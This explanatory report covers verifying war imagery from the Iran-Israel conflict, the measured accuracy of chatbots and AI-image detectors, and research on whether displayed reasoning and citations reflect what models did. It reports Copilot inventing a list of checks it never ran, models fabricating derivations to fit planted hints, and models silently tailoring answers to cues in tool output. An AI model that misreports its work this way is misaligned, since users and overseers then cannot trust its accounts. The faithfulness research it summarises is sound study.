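A chain in which every step must hold is less reliable than any one of its steps. If five steps are each 95% reliable and fail independently, all five will hold about 77% of the time (0.95^5). One poor step can lower the chain's reliability more than several slightly imperfect ones. A chain with four steps at 99% and one at 60% holds 58% of the time, and making the four good steps perfect would raise that only to 60%. Similarly, more careful geolocation would not have corrected the BBC's check of the Evin clip.

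These percentages are the chance that the reasoning holds, which is different from the chance that the conclusion is true. A claim can survive the failure of one argument for it if other evidence supports it separately. Bayes' rule gives the combined effect of independent evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio for the first piece × ratio for the second × …

Each ratio is the probability of that piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and each piece of evidence is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

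| Evidence | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One piece | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| Two independent pieces | 6.25 to 1 | 86% |
| Three independent pieces | 31.25 to 1 | 97% |
| Three pieces from one upload | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |

If an investigator discards one of three independent pieces of evidence, the probability that the conclusion is true falls from 97% to 86%, but a chain that loses a necessary step no longer supports its conclusion at all.

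Amnesty International's investigation of the Evin strike shows the advantage of converging evidence. Its researchers analysed satellite images, verified 22 videos and 59 photographs, and interviewed 23 people. They judged the clip of the gate to be manipulated, but this did not change their finding that Israel had bombed the prison, which the Israeli military had also confirmed. However, eleven of the interviewees were former prisoners passing on what people connected with the prison had told them, so some of their accounts may come from the same witnesses and not count as separate evidence.

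Three copies of one upload provide no more evidence than the original because the reposts would appear whether the video was genuine or fake. Once an investigator has counted the original, each copy has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged. Separate sources can also partly overlap, in which case the probability is between 56% and 97%.

### Copies that look like confirmation

BBC Verify's first post on the Evin clip mentioned that both Iranian media and Israel's foreign minister had shared it. Agreement between enemies is usually good evidence, since they have little reason to support each other's falsehoods, but here both sides had shared the same clip, so their agreement added very little to the evidence that it was genuine.

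A larger case came to light in March 2026. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) describes how AI-generated and altered pictures reached newsrooms across Europe through established photo agencies. Der Spiegel had obtained such material through dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago Images. All three got it from the French agency Abaca Press, which got it from the Iranian agency SalamPix. An editor who found a picture in all three databases could easily have taken this for confirmation, although all three copies came from SalamPix. The Dutch agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs from its database after suspecting that some were manipulated. DW found that it had published SalamPix pictures too.

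German media law generally allows outlets to rely on what agencies supply, and checking everything would be impractical when DW alone receives about 140,000 agency pictures a day. Relying on AP for Hana's photograph of the girl in Gaza was still more reasonable than relying on the agencies that supplied Der Spiegel with SalamPix's work, because Hana took his picture for AP, while those agencies were passing on pictures that had already come through intermediaries. A credit line is more useful to an investigator if it names the photographer as well as the distributor.

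Fact-checks can take evidence from earlier reports in the same way. When the Borhan Street video circulated again in 2026 as new footage, NewsMeter's *Israel airstrikes in Iran destroy busy traffic junction?* traced it to The New Arab's report of July 2025, which was enough to prove that the footage was old. NewsMeter also stated that the footage showed the strike of 15 June, but The New Arab had reported the argument over whether the video was authentic. Counting NewsMeter as another organisation that accepts the video would not make its authenticity any more certain.

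### Choosing the evidence

Investigators can also go wrong by publishing only the results that suit their conclusion. Suppose someone runs a genuine video through ten detection tools, each of which wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos as fake. If the tools err independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will flag the video. Readers who see only that result can reproduce it exactly and still be misled. They would need to know about the other nine tools, which is a reason to record failed searches and tests even where the Berkeley Protocol does not require a full log.

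This kind of selection need not be dishonest. People tend to examine evidence less closely when it supports what they already believe or hope to show, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. SBS's *'A massive reality check'* describes how Niv Sadrolodabaee, a journalist with the broadcaster's Persian service, was nearly misled this way. Sources had told Sadrolodabaee of fears that political prisoners in Iran were being mistreated, and a video then appeared that seemed to show prisoners moving into Evin. The video was fake, but it fitted the story perfectly.

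The same habit can lead people to dismiss genuine pictures. After a strike on Tehran's Niloofar Square on 1 March 2026, an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of Erfan Kouchari's photographs from the scene. The user added answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, which can describe checks they never made, and declared the pictures "very likely all AI-generated". Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* identifies the photographs as authentic. Kouchari had taken them for a state-affiliated news outlet, which justified checking them carefully but was not evidence that they were fake.

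## How often are AI answers about what is real or true correct?

The chatbots were wrong about Kouchari's photographs, but examples like this don't show how common such mistakes are. To estimate that, testers have to ask many questions whose answers they know. Their results since 2025 range from 5% to 96%, mostly because they asked for different things and supplied different amounts of evidence.

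### Photographs and video in 2025

In the summer of 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots on ten photographs that agency photojournalists had taken at news events. The chatbots were Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5). The testers asked whether each photo was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. According to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, 14 of 280 answers (5%) gave the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model, did so just over a quarter of the time.

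News outlets had published all ten pictures widely, so a fact-checker could have answered fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched for the description, which often fits many other pictures. For example, o4-mini-high mistook a Moroccan kitchen damaged by an earthquake for a Ukrainian one damaged by shelling. Grok identified a shirt with "Venice Beach" on it in a photograph of floods in Valencia and placed the scene in Venice. Once a chatbot had the wrong place, it often got the date and photographer wrong too. GPT-5 seemed to run real image searches occasionally, which partly explains its better score.

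The chatbots also did badly at judging whether a picture was real, which is a less strict test than naming the photographer and all that many people want to know. Each chatbot called at least one of the ten genuine photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. Some changed their verdict when the testers uploaded a screenshot instead of the downloaded file. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, saying that "a thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable news outlets, although such outlets had published it. Because all ten photographs were genuine, the test did not measure how often the chatbots would catch a fake.

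The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) studied Grok's public answers during the first days of the Israel-Iran war. Grok published about 450,000 posts between 12 and 15 June 2025. The researchers used an AI model to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict, almost half of which dealt with misinformation and verification. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* gives no overall error rate for these posts but examines one case closely. An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies.

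At first, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% confirmed the damage but named a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also said the video showed the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. The replies improved once a Community Note appeared under the post. Volunteers and, since 2025, AI programs write these notes, which X shows if raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Much of the improvement came from this outside check, which Grok cited 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. A few replies still called the footage real.

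Grok was more consistent about a written rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In all of the more than 170 replies DFRLab examined, Grok said it could not verify the claim.

Similar mistakes continued into 2026. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that Grok attributed a genuine video of burning drainage canals in Tehran to a 2017 California wildfire, and said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found multiple errors when it began routinely asking Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini questions that February. RTÉ chose its examples because Grok had got them wrong, so they can't show whether Grok had become more accurate since the previous summer.

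### Newer models and images

By autumn 2026, the companies had replaced the models in the Tow Center's test several times. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the eight general-purpose models, catching 60.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the genuine photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 40.5% and wrongly flagged 1.7%.

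These models rarely call a real press photograph AI-generated, a mistake the Tow Center found in every chatbot it tested. But GPT-5.6 Sol accepted more than half of the fakes as real. The test was hard because the models saw only the image, and the testers turned the models' extended reasoning off or set it low. However, some of the images may have been in the training data, which would inflate the scores.

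The models also relied heavily on clues around the picture. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the original post and a version cropped to the image. Gemini caught 77.8% of the uncropped posts and 60.3% of the crops, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 61.9% to 34.1%. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a picture of a train because it carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the same picture as plausible news footage once the watermark was removed. A human checker would sensibly use the watermark too, but anyone who wants to deceive people can crop it out.

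Small edits were harder still to detect. The researchers tested 20 edited pictures alongside the originals, and in 17 of these pairs most systems accepted both versions as real. One pair came from a dispute over fire safety, in which someone had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems accepted the original and rejected the edit.

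Detection rates also depend on which program generated the image. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a test on synthetic legal evidence, four general-purpose models caught an average of 97.6% of the images from a generator called Qwen but only 5.9% of those from Gemini 3 Pro. People caught 93.0% and 48.5%, respectively. Across all generators, people caught 65.4% and the models 44.1%. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), which used pictures of faces, Gemini 3's images were also the hardest to catch, but six models still caught an average of 50.4% of them. The models caught 80.6% of the faces from Flux 2, another generator, which was the highest rate in that test, while the models in the legal test caught only 19.8% of Flux 2's images. A detection rate measured on one kind of picture may therefore not hold for another, even when the same generator made both.

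All of these tests are about whether AI made or altered an image. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems could judge if the situation in an image was factual, regardless of how the image was made. Of its 1,527 images, 377 showed situations that the evidence supported and 1,150 showed situations that it refuted. The paper reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of a system's success rates on the two groups. Guessing at random or always choosing the larger group scores 50%.

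| Model | Balanced accuracy | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, image only | 75.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with search and comparison tools | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, image only | 75.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with search and comparison tools | 81.6% | 42.9% |

The last column shows how often the explanation passed a strict test of whether it gave enough evidence. When the models only looked at the picture, their verdicts were fairly accurate but almost never came with evidence that could settle the matter. Tools for searching the web and comparing images raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by only about two points but its evidence score by 47. Anyone who compared only the verdicts would conclude that the tools made little difference. Even with the tools, about half of GPT-5.5's explanations still failed the test.

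### What an alarm from a detector is worth

Newsrooms and members of the public also use programs built specifically to detect AI-generated images. Developers train these detectors on genuine and generated pictures to recognize statistical traces that generators leave. The detector gives each new picture a score, often between 0 and 1, and labels it AI-generated if the score passes a threshold such as 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more genuine pictures.

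It is tempting to read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the picture is fake. That chance also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the pictures that people are checking:

share of alarms that are right = (base rate × share of fakes caught) ÷ (base rate × share of fakes caught + (1 − base rate) × share of real pictures flagged)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real pictures. If 5% of pictures are fake, then 1,000 pictures include 50 fakes, and the detector catches 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 real ones, so only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are right. If half the pictures are fake, the same detector catches 450 of 500 fakes and flags 50 of 500 real pictures, so 90% of its alarms are right.

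The same calculation works with the rates that Yu and colleagues measured on images that had circulated online:

| System | Fakes caught | Real pictures flagged | Alarms right if 5% are fake | Alarms right if 50% are fake | "Real" verdicts right if 50% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 10% | 32% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 67% | 97% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 55% | 96% | 62% |
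| Average of ten visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 11% | 70% | 55% |

A "fake" verdict from Gemini is worth taking seriously whether half the pictures are fake or only 5% are. Its "real" verdicts are less informative because it misses many fakes. When half the pictures are fake, the average visual detector's "real" verdicts are right only slightly more than half the time. When 5% are fake, about 96% of its "real" verdicts are right, but labeling every picture real would be right 95% of the time.

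Detectors often look much better in their developers' tests. One of the ten, PE-518, had an average balanced accuracy of 95.0% on eight other collections of images, but only 60.6% on the images that Yu and colleagues gathered. A different threshold would not have fixed this, because all ten detectors had become worse at scoring fakes above real photographs, and moving the threshold does not change the order of the scores.

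False alarm rates also vary. A detector called PGC wrongly flagged 14.6% of the real photographs in WildAIGC-Bench. Its rate reached 80.6% in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which covers newer image generators, because it tended to flag real pictures with complex textures or blemishes. In the test on legal evidence, three older detectors correctly identified at least 97.5% of the real pictures as real, but the best of them caught only 9.2% of 1,200 synthetic images. One caught none, though it would have seemed excellent to people who tried it only on their own photographs.

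To interpret an alarm, a reader needs two error rates measured on similar pictures and some idea of how common fakes are among them, none of which a score provides. The reader has to estimate how common fakes are from information about the picture, such as who posted it and whether fakes of the same event are circulating, which an investigator would look for anyway.

### Written claims

In Wack and Warren's sample of queries to Grok, 89.8% of the answered queries were about whether a stated claim was true, 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic, and 4.6% were about whether someone had really said something.

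*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study so far of fact-checking requests to AI bots. A later version of the paper reports about 1.56 million requests to Grok and Perplexity. Fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The researchers compared the bots' answers with the ratings of professional fact-checkers. According to Wack and Warren, the later version covers 188 posts that three hired professionals rated. Grok-3's verdict agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

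The result suggests that Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker about as often as another professional would. Its 57.9% agreement rate isn't an accuracy rate, because the professionals often disagreed with one another and even a perfect system would have disagreed with some of them. The estimate isn't very stable. In the February 2026 version, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and they agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, a much wider gap.

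Similar rates of agreement can also reflect different kinds of mistakes. Two fact-checkers might differ over whether a politician's exaggeration counts as false, while a chatbot might date a photograph to the wrong decade. Each counts as one disagreement, but the chatbot's mistake is more serious. Renault and colleagues also found that Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6% of the posts that both rated. Compared with Community Notes, the bots seemed too generous. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* reports that they rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that the notes called misleading.

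Better evidence can greatly improve these results. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Matthew DeVerna and his co-authors asked the models to match the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had given to more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers measured performance with macro F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight. From memory alone, the models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find anything useful.

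The researchers then supplied relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles, and the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. PolitiFact had also provided the correct answers, so the models did well largely by finding and applying an existing fact-check. This is useful for a recurring rumour, but much less so for a new claim that no professional has checked.

Bad evidence can make a model less accurate than no evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, the dataset of claims broken into questions and answers. Given only the claim, the model got 51 right (81.0%). With the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, it got 55 right (87.3%). With passages that a simple word-matching search had retrieved, it got only 24 right (38.1%). The sample is too small for the difference between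 51 and 55 to mean much, but the drop to 24 is large.

The score of 81.0% without evidence probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the claims are at least three years old and published fact-checks of them may have been in its training data. Poor evidence lowered the score less on 55 claims about climate science, where Claude scored 69.1% with only the claim, 60.0% with the retrieved passages and 70.9% with the best evidence.

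The strongest models make few mistakes when testers give them the right evidence. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims against supplied evidence. The system, whose models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, scored 96.2% on the task's development set. However, the claims came in pairs, and the system used the pairing to help choose its answers. Someone asking a chatbot about a single post has no paired claim to give it, and usually doesn't have the evidence either.

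In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran the test closest to ordinary use. They tested the six chatbots that Americans use most (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story they asked a neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and a leading one that assumed it had, making 30 questions in all. All six chatbots could search the web.

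NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* counted an answer as a debunking only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

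The other answers were either muddled or complete failures. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment was muddled. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and added only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. A reader who stopped before then would have believed the story.

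NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. The chatbots were less likely to fail completely, even though the search engines had an easier test. NPR counted a first page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story most of the time.

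The chatbots did well, but every story in NPR's test was false, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would have done well too. Grok judged true 51.4% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample on which it gave a clear verdict, so a useful checker also needs to recognise accurate claims, which NPR's test could not measure. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal searches.

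### The case for a quick verdict

The BBC spent three months investigating the killings at Zelevet. Nobody will do that for most posts people wonder about, so the alternative to a quick verdict is usually no check at all. Grok answers while people are still reading the thread, and anyone can ask it.

Wack and Warren found that, of 29,294 posts users had asked Grok about, 84.4% never received a Community Note of any kind and only 3.3% had one on display. Grok can also tell people that something is true, which other services rarely do, so someone who wrongly doubts an accurate report may have no other way to get it confirmed. X does not display notes that confirm a post, and only 11% of articles from PolitiFact and 29% from Snopes, both fact-checking sites, carry a verdict of true or mostly true.

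*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that Grok's replies typically reached small audiences. About 77% of the users called on Grok only once. A single good answer will therefore seldom correct a rumour for everyone who saw it, and Grok's advantage is that it answers questions about many different posts.

On average, AI answers are reasonably good. Grok-3 agreed with professionals almost as often as they agreed with each other, and the chatbots in NPR's test handled propaganda better than a page of search results did. For a low-stakes question, an answer that is right three times in four is useful, as long as people treat it as a first indication. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when he looks for sources outside his own field. However,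 he uses them to find evidence, a benefit that people miss if they read only the verdict.

### One answer at a time

Mantzarlis (2026) wrote in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that Grok may be more right than wrong at scale, but strongly advised against trusting it for a single judgement on breaking news or images of war. Grok could be right on average and still be unreliable on these subjects, because the average includes easier questions.

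Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about settled matters and 40% of the time about events from the past hour. If four questions in five are about settled matters, its overall accuracy is 84%. A reader who applies that figure to a video posted twenty minutes ago will be more than twice as confident as they should be. These numbers are invented, but accuracy on AI-generated images varies just as much from one image generator to another, and a reader usually doesn't know which generator made a picture. Most published tests on written claims also use old claims. DeVerna and his co-authors warn that their models might do worse on breaking news, which is when people most want help.

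Asking again may help if the chatbot's mistakes are random. If each reply has a two-in-three chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of three replies will be right about 74% of the time. Grok's replies about the airport video varied enough for this to be worth trying. But Grok kept attributing the burning canals in Tehran to a wildfire in California, even when a user supplied footage of the wildfire for comparison, so three identical replies would have looked like strong confirmation of a mistake.

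A second system has the same limitation, because different systems often make the same mistakes. In Yu and colleagues' test, at least three-quarters of the 24 systems accepted each of 222 fakes, 37% of the total. Gemini missed 240 fakes, and B-Free, one of the better visual detectors, caught 79 of those. Using both would still miss the other 161 and would cause more false alarms.

Readers also can't rely on how certain an answer sounds. The Tow Center's testers saw chatbots hedge on correct answers and state wrong ones confidently. Copilot supported one wrong answer with an invented report of the checks it had run. Turning on "Deep Research" or extended thinking made the chatbots more willing to answer, but not necessarily more accurate.

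## Does the reasoning an AI system displays show what it did?

The Tow Center's testers uploaded a screenshot of a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar to Copilot, which invented a report of its checks that read much like an investigator's notes. According to CJR, Copilot claimed to have extracted the picture's metadata, run reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, used Bellingcat's Shadow Finder, and looked up the photo credit in US copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

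A reader who doubted the report could have tested every part of it:

| Copilot's claim | How a reader could test it |
|---|---|
| It extracted metadata | Open the file in a metadata viewer. The screenshot contained none. |
| Three reverse image searches supported the answer | Run them. News outlets had published the photograph, so the results should lead to Myanmar. Any copy from before 23 June would also disprove the date. |
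| Shadow Finder supported the location | Ask for the shadow measurements and the time. Even with those, the tool cannot pick out a cathedral. |
| Copyright records confirmed the credit | Ask for the registration number and look it up. |
| The picture shows Saint Basil's | Compare it with any photograph of the cathedral. |

The report gave a doubter more to check than the single word "Moscow" would have. But a reader who tested none of the items could not have told the list from a genuine one. A language model can list five checks as easily as one, so a long, detailed list is weak evidence that the checks took place.

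### What each kind of record can prove

An AI answer can come with displayed reasoning, citations or a tool log. Displayed reasoning, which researchers often call a chain of thought, is text that the model writes about how it reached its answer. The text alone doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way, although a reader can still test any argument it contains. A reader can also compare a cited page with the claim, but the model may not have used that page, even if the link works.

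The software that runs a model's searches writes the tool log, so the model cannot add a search that never happened. A complete log of Copilot's session would have contained none of the checks Copilot described. A log would also have shown whether GPT-5 ran its "thorough reverse search" with the Reuters photograph or only with a description of it.

Even a complete log of a model's actions doesn't show how it used the pages it retrieved to write its answer. The model may have misread a page or ignored it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on AI research tools, argues that a record of actions is not enough and that each key claim should link to the specific evidence for it.

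### Planting a hint

Faithfulness, the degree to which displayed reasoning matches what actually produced the answer, is hard to measure because a model's computation is not written in sentences that can be compared with that reasoning. Researchers get around this by adding an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers look for any mention of it in the reasoning.

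faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

In an early experiment published in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always came in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. The models instead gave detailed arguments for their wrong answers.

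Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Newer results are higher, but they vary too much for a single percentage to describe how faithful a model is. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, an increase Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same answers differently raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

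The differences between hints matter more for fact-checking. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim about their own previous answer 35.5% of the time. People who ask a chatbot about a post often supply the last two kinds of hint by mentioning what an expert said or what the chatbot told them earlier.

Most users also see less of the reasoning than the researchers did. The companies behind several leading models show users only a summary, and someone who reads a chatbot's reply under a post usually sees only the answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

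A fact-checking system that searches the web also takes in text that its user never reads. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models questions such as how to approach a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added signs of the user's preferences, for instance that the user was a conservative, and put identical text either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails or notes.

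All 15 models were less likely to say they were tailoring the answer when signs of the preference came through the tool than when they came in the user's own message. The share of answers that silently followed the preference was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with the tool. Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often silently tailored answers to the user's own message.

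These were preferences, not evidence, so the rates may not apply to a chatbot that reads a slanted news page. The risk is similar, though, and harder for users to spot than the effect of a leading question, because they know what they asked but need a log to see what the search returned.

### Informative without being complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has argued that such tests are too strict. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats written reasoning as a scratchpad. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so it is unsurprising that its reasoning doesn't mention the hint. If a task needs several steps, the model has to use the scratchpad, where a reader can see what it wrote.

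To test this, the researchers gave Claude and Qwen models maths problems the models could not solve, along with clues that took work to decipher. Among the 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, they found only three where the reasoning plausibly left out both the steps and the fact that the model had used a clue. Another model, which read the reasoning without seeing the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases in which a clue had supplied the answer and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine solutions.

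Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a related objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. When they sampled 16 responses from Gemma 3, a small Google model, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor's hint rose to nearly 90%. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. Chatbot users normally read one response, so a disclosure somewhere among 16 doesn't help them much.

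The objections are strongest for work that a model has to write out, such as calculating the sun's elevation from a shadow. Many influences on a fact-check are simpler, such as a user's remark that a fire was in Los Angeles, which a model doesn't need to decipher. METR's detector also caught most uses of simple clues, but on hard maths problems, where an answer without a solution stands out. A statement like "The skyline looks like Kyiv" doesn't require comparable working, so a reader wouldn't notice that any was missing.

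Gema and colleagues tried something closer to this. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna to score how far each response had been tailored to the user. When only one of two responses followed the planted preference, the model gave that one the higher score between 71% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing the model the reasoning as well as the answer raised that rate by at most two percentage points.

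Reasoning that doesn't show how a model reached its answer can still contain a valid check. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up the arithmetic to fit. Anyone who recalculated the cosine could have caught the error without knowing how the model worked.

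A false step in the written reasoning does not always mean the answer is wrong. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Its answer is right even though it does not follow from the written steps.

The faithfulness of displayed reasoning matters most for steps a reader cannot repeat. If a chatbot gives coordinates for a photograph of a ridge, it makes little difference whether it studied the ridge or guessed, because the reader can look at the ridge too. If it says the light in a photograph "looks artificial", the reader has to trust that this impression exists and that it led to the verdict.

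### Whether citations support the claims

Readers can check a citation without knowing anything about the model. They may find that the model invented the source, that the source doesn't support the claim, or that the source supports the claim but is unreliable.

Estimates of how often AI systems invent sources vary. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives a figure of 3% to 13% for fabricated web addresses. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on biomedical questions, only 0.7% of 4,863 citations were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. The model that judged them read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support deeper in some papers. A program that only checked whether the sources existed would have passed almost all of the citations.

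*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the summaries that Google places above its search results. The researchers, from Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

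About one claim in nine (11.0%) lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. One overview said that the crewed Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its sources said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a site that none of its sources mentioned.

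The true share of unsupported claims may be lower because Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed before the researchers saved them. The language model's verdicts seem to have been accurate, since two people rechecked 100 of them and agreed with 98.

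A claim without support can still be true. Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's overviews on 1,609 factual questions and found that about 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi required support for every claim in an overview, which is a much stricter standard than scoring claims one by one. If each of 12 claims had an independent 89% chance of being supported, only about 25% of overviews would pass (0.89^12). Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% passed, so unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews.

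An AI system's answers can also become more accurate while the pages it links to support them less well. The Decoder reports that accuracy in Oumi's test improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

Research agents, which run many searches and then write a report with citations, did worse in an audit by staff at the consulting firm PwC. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the linked pages supported only 39% of the claims from GPT-5 Mini, the weakest of the 11, and 77% from Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest.

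Onweller and colleagues' audit was strict. They applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. They also compared each claim with the specific page it linked to, while the Google study accepted support from any page the overview cited. The stricter comparison is closer to what a reader does when clicking a link to check a sentence.

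More searching made the citations less reliable. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. A report with a long tool log can therefore still be badly supported.

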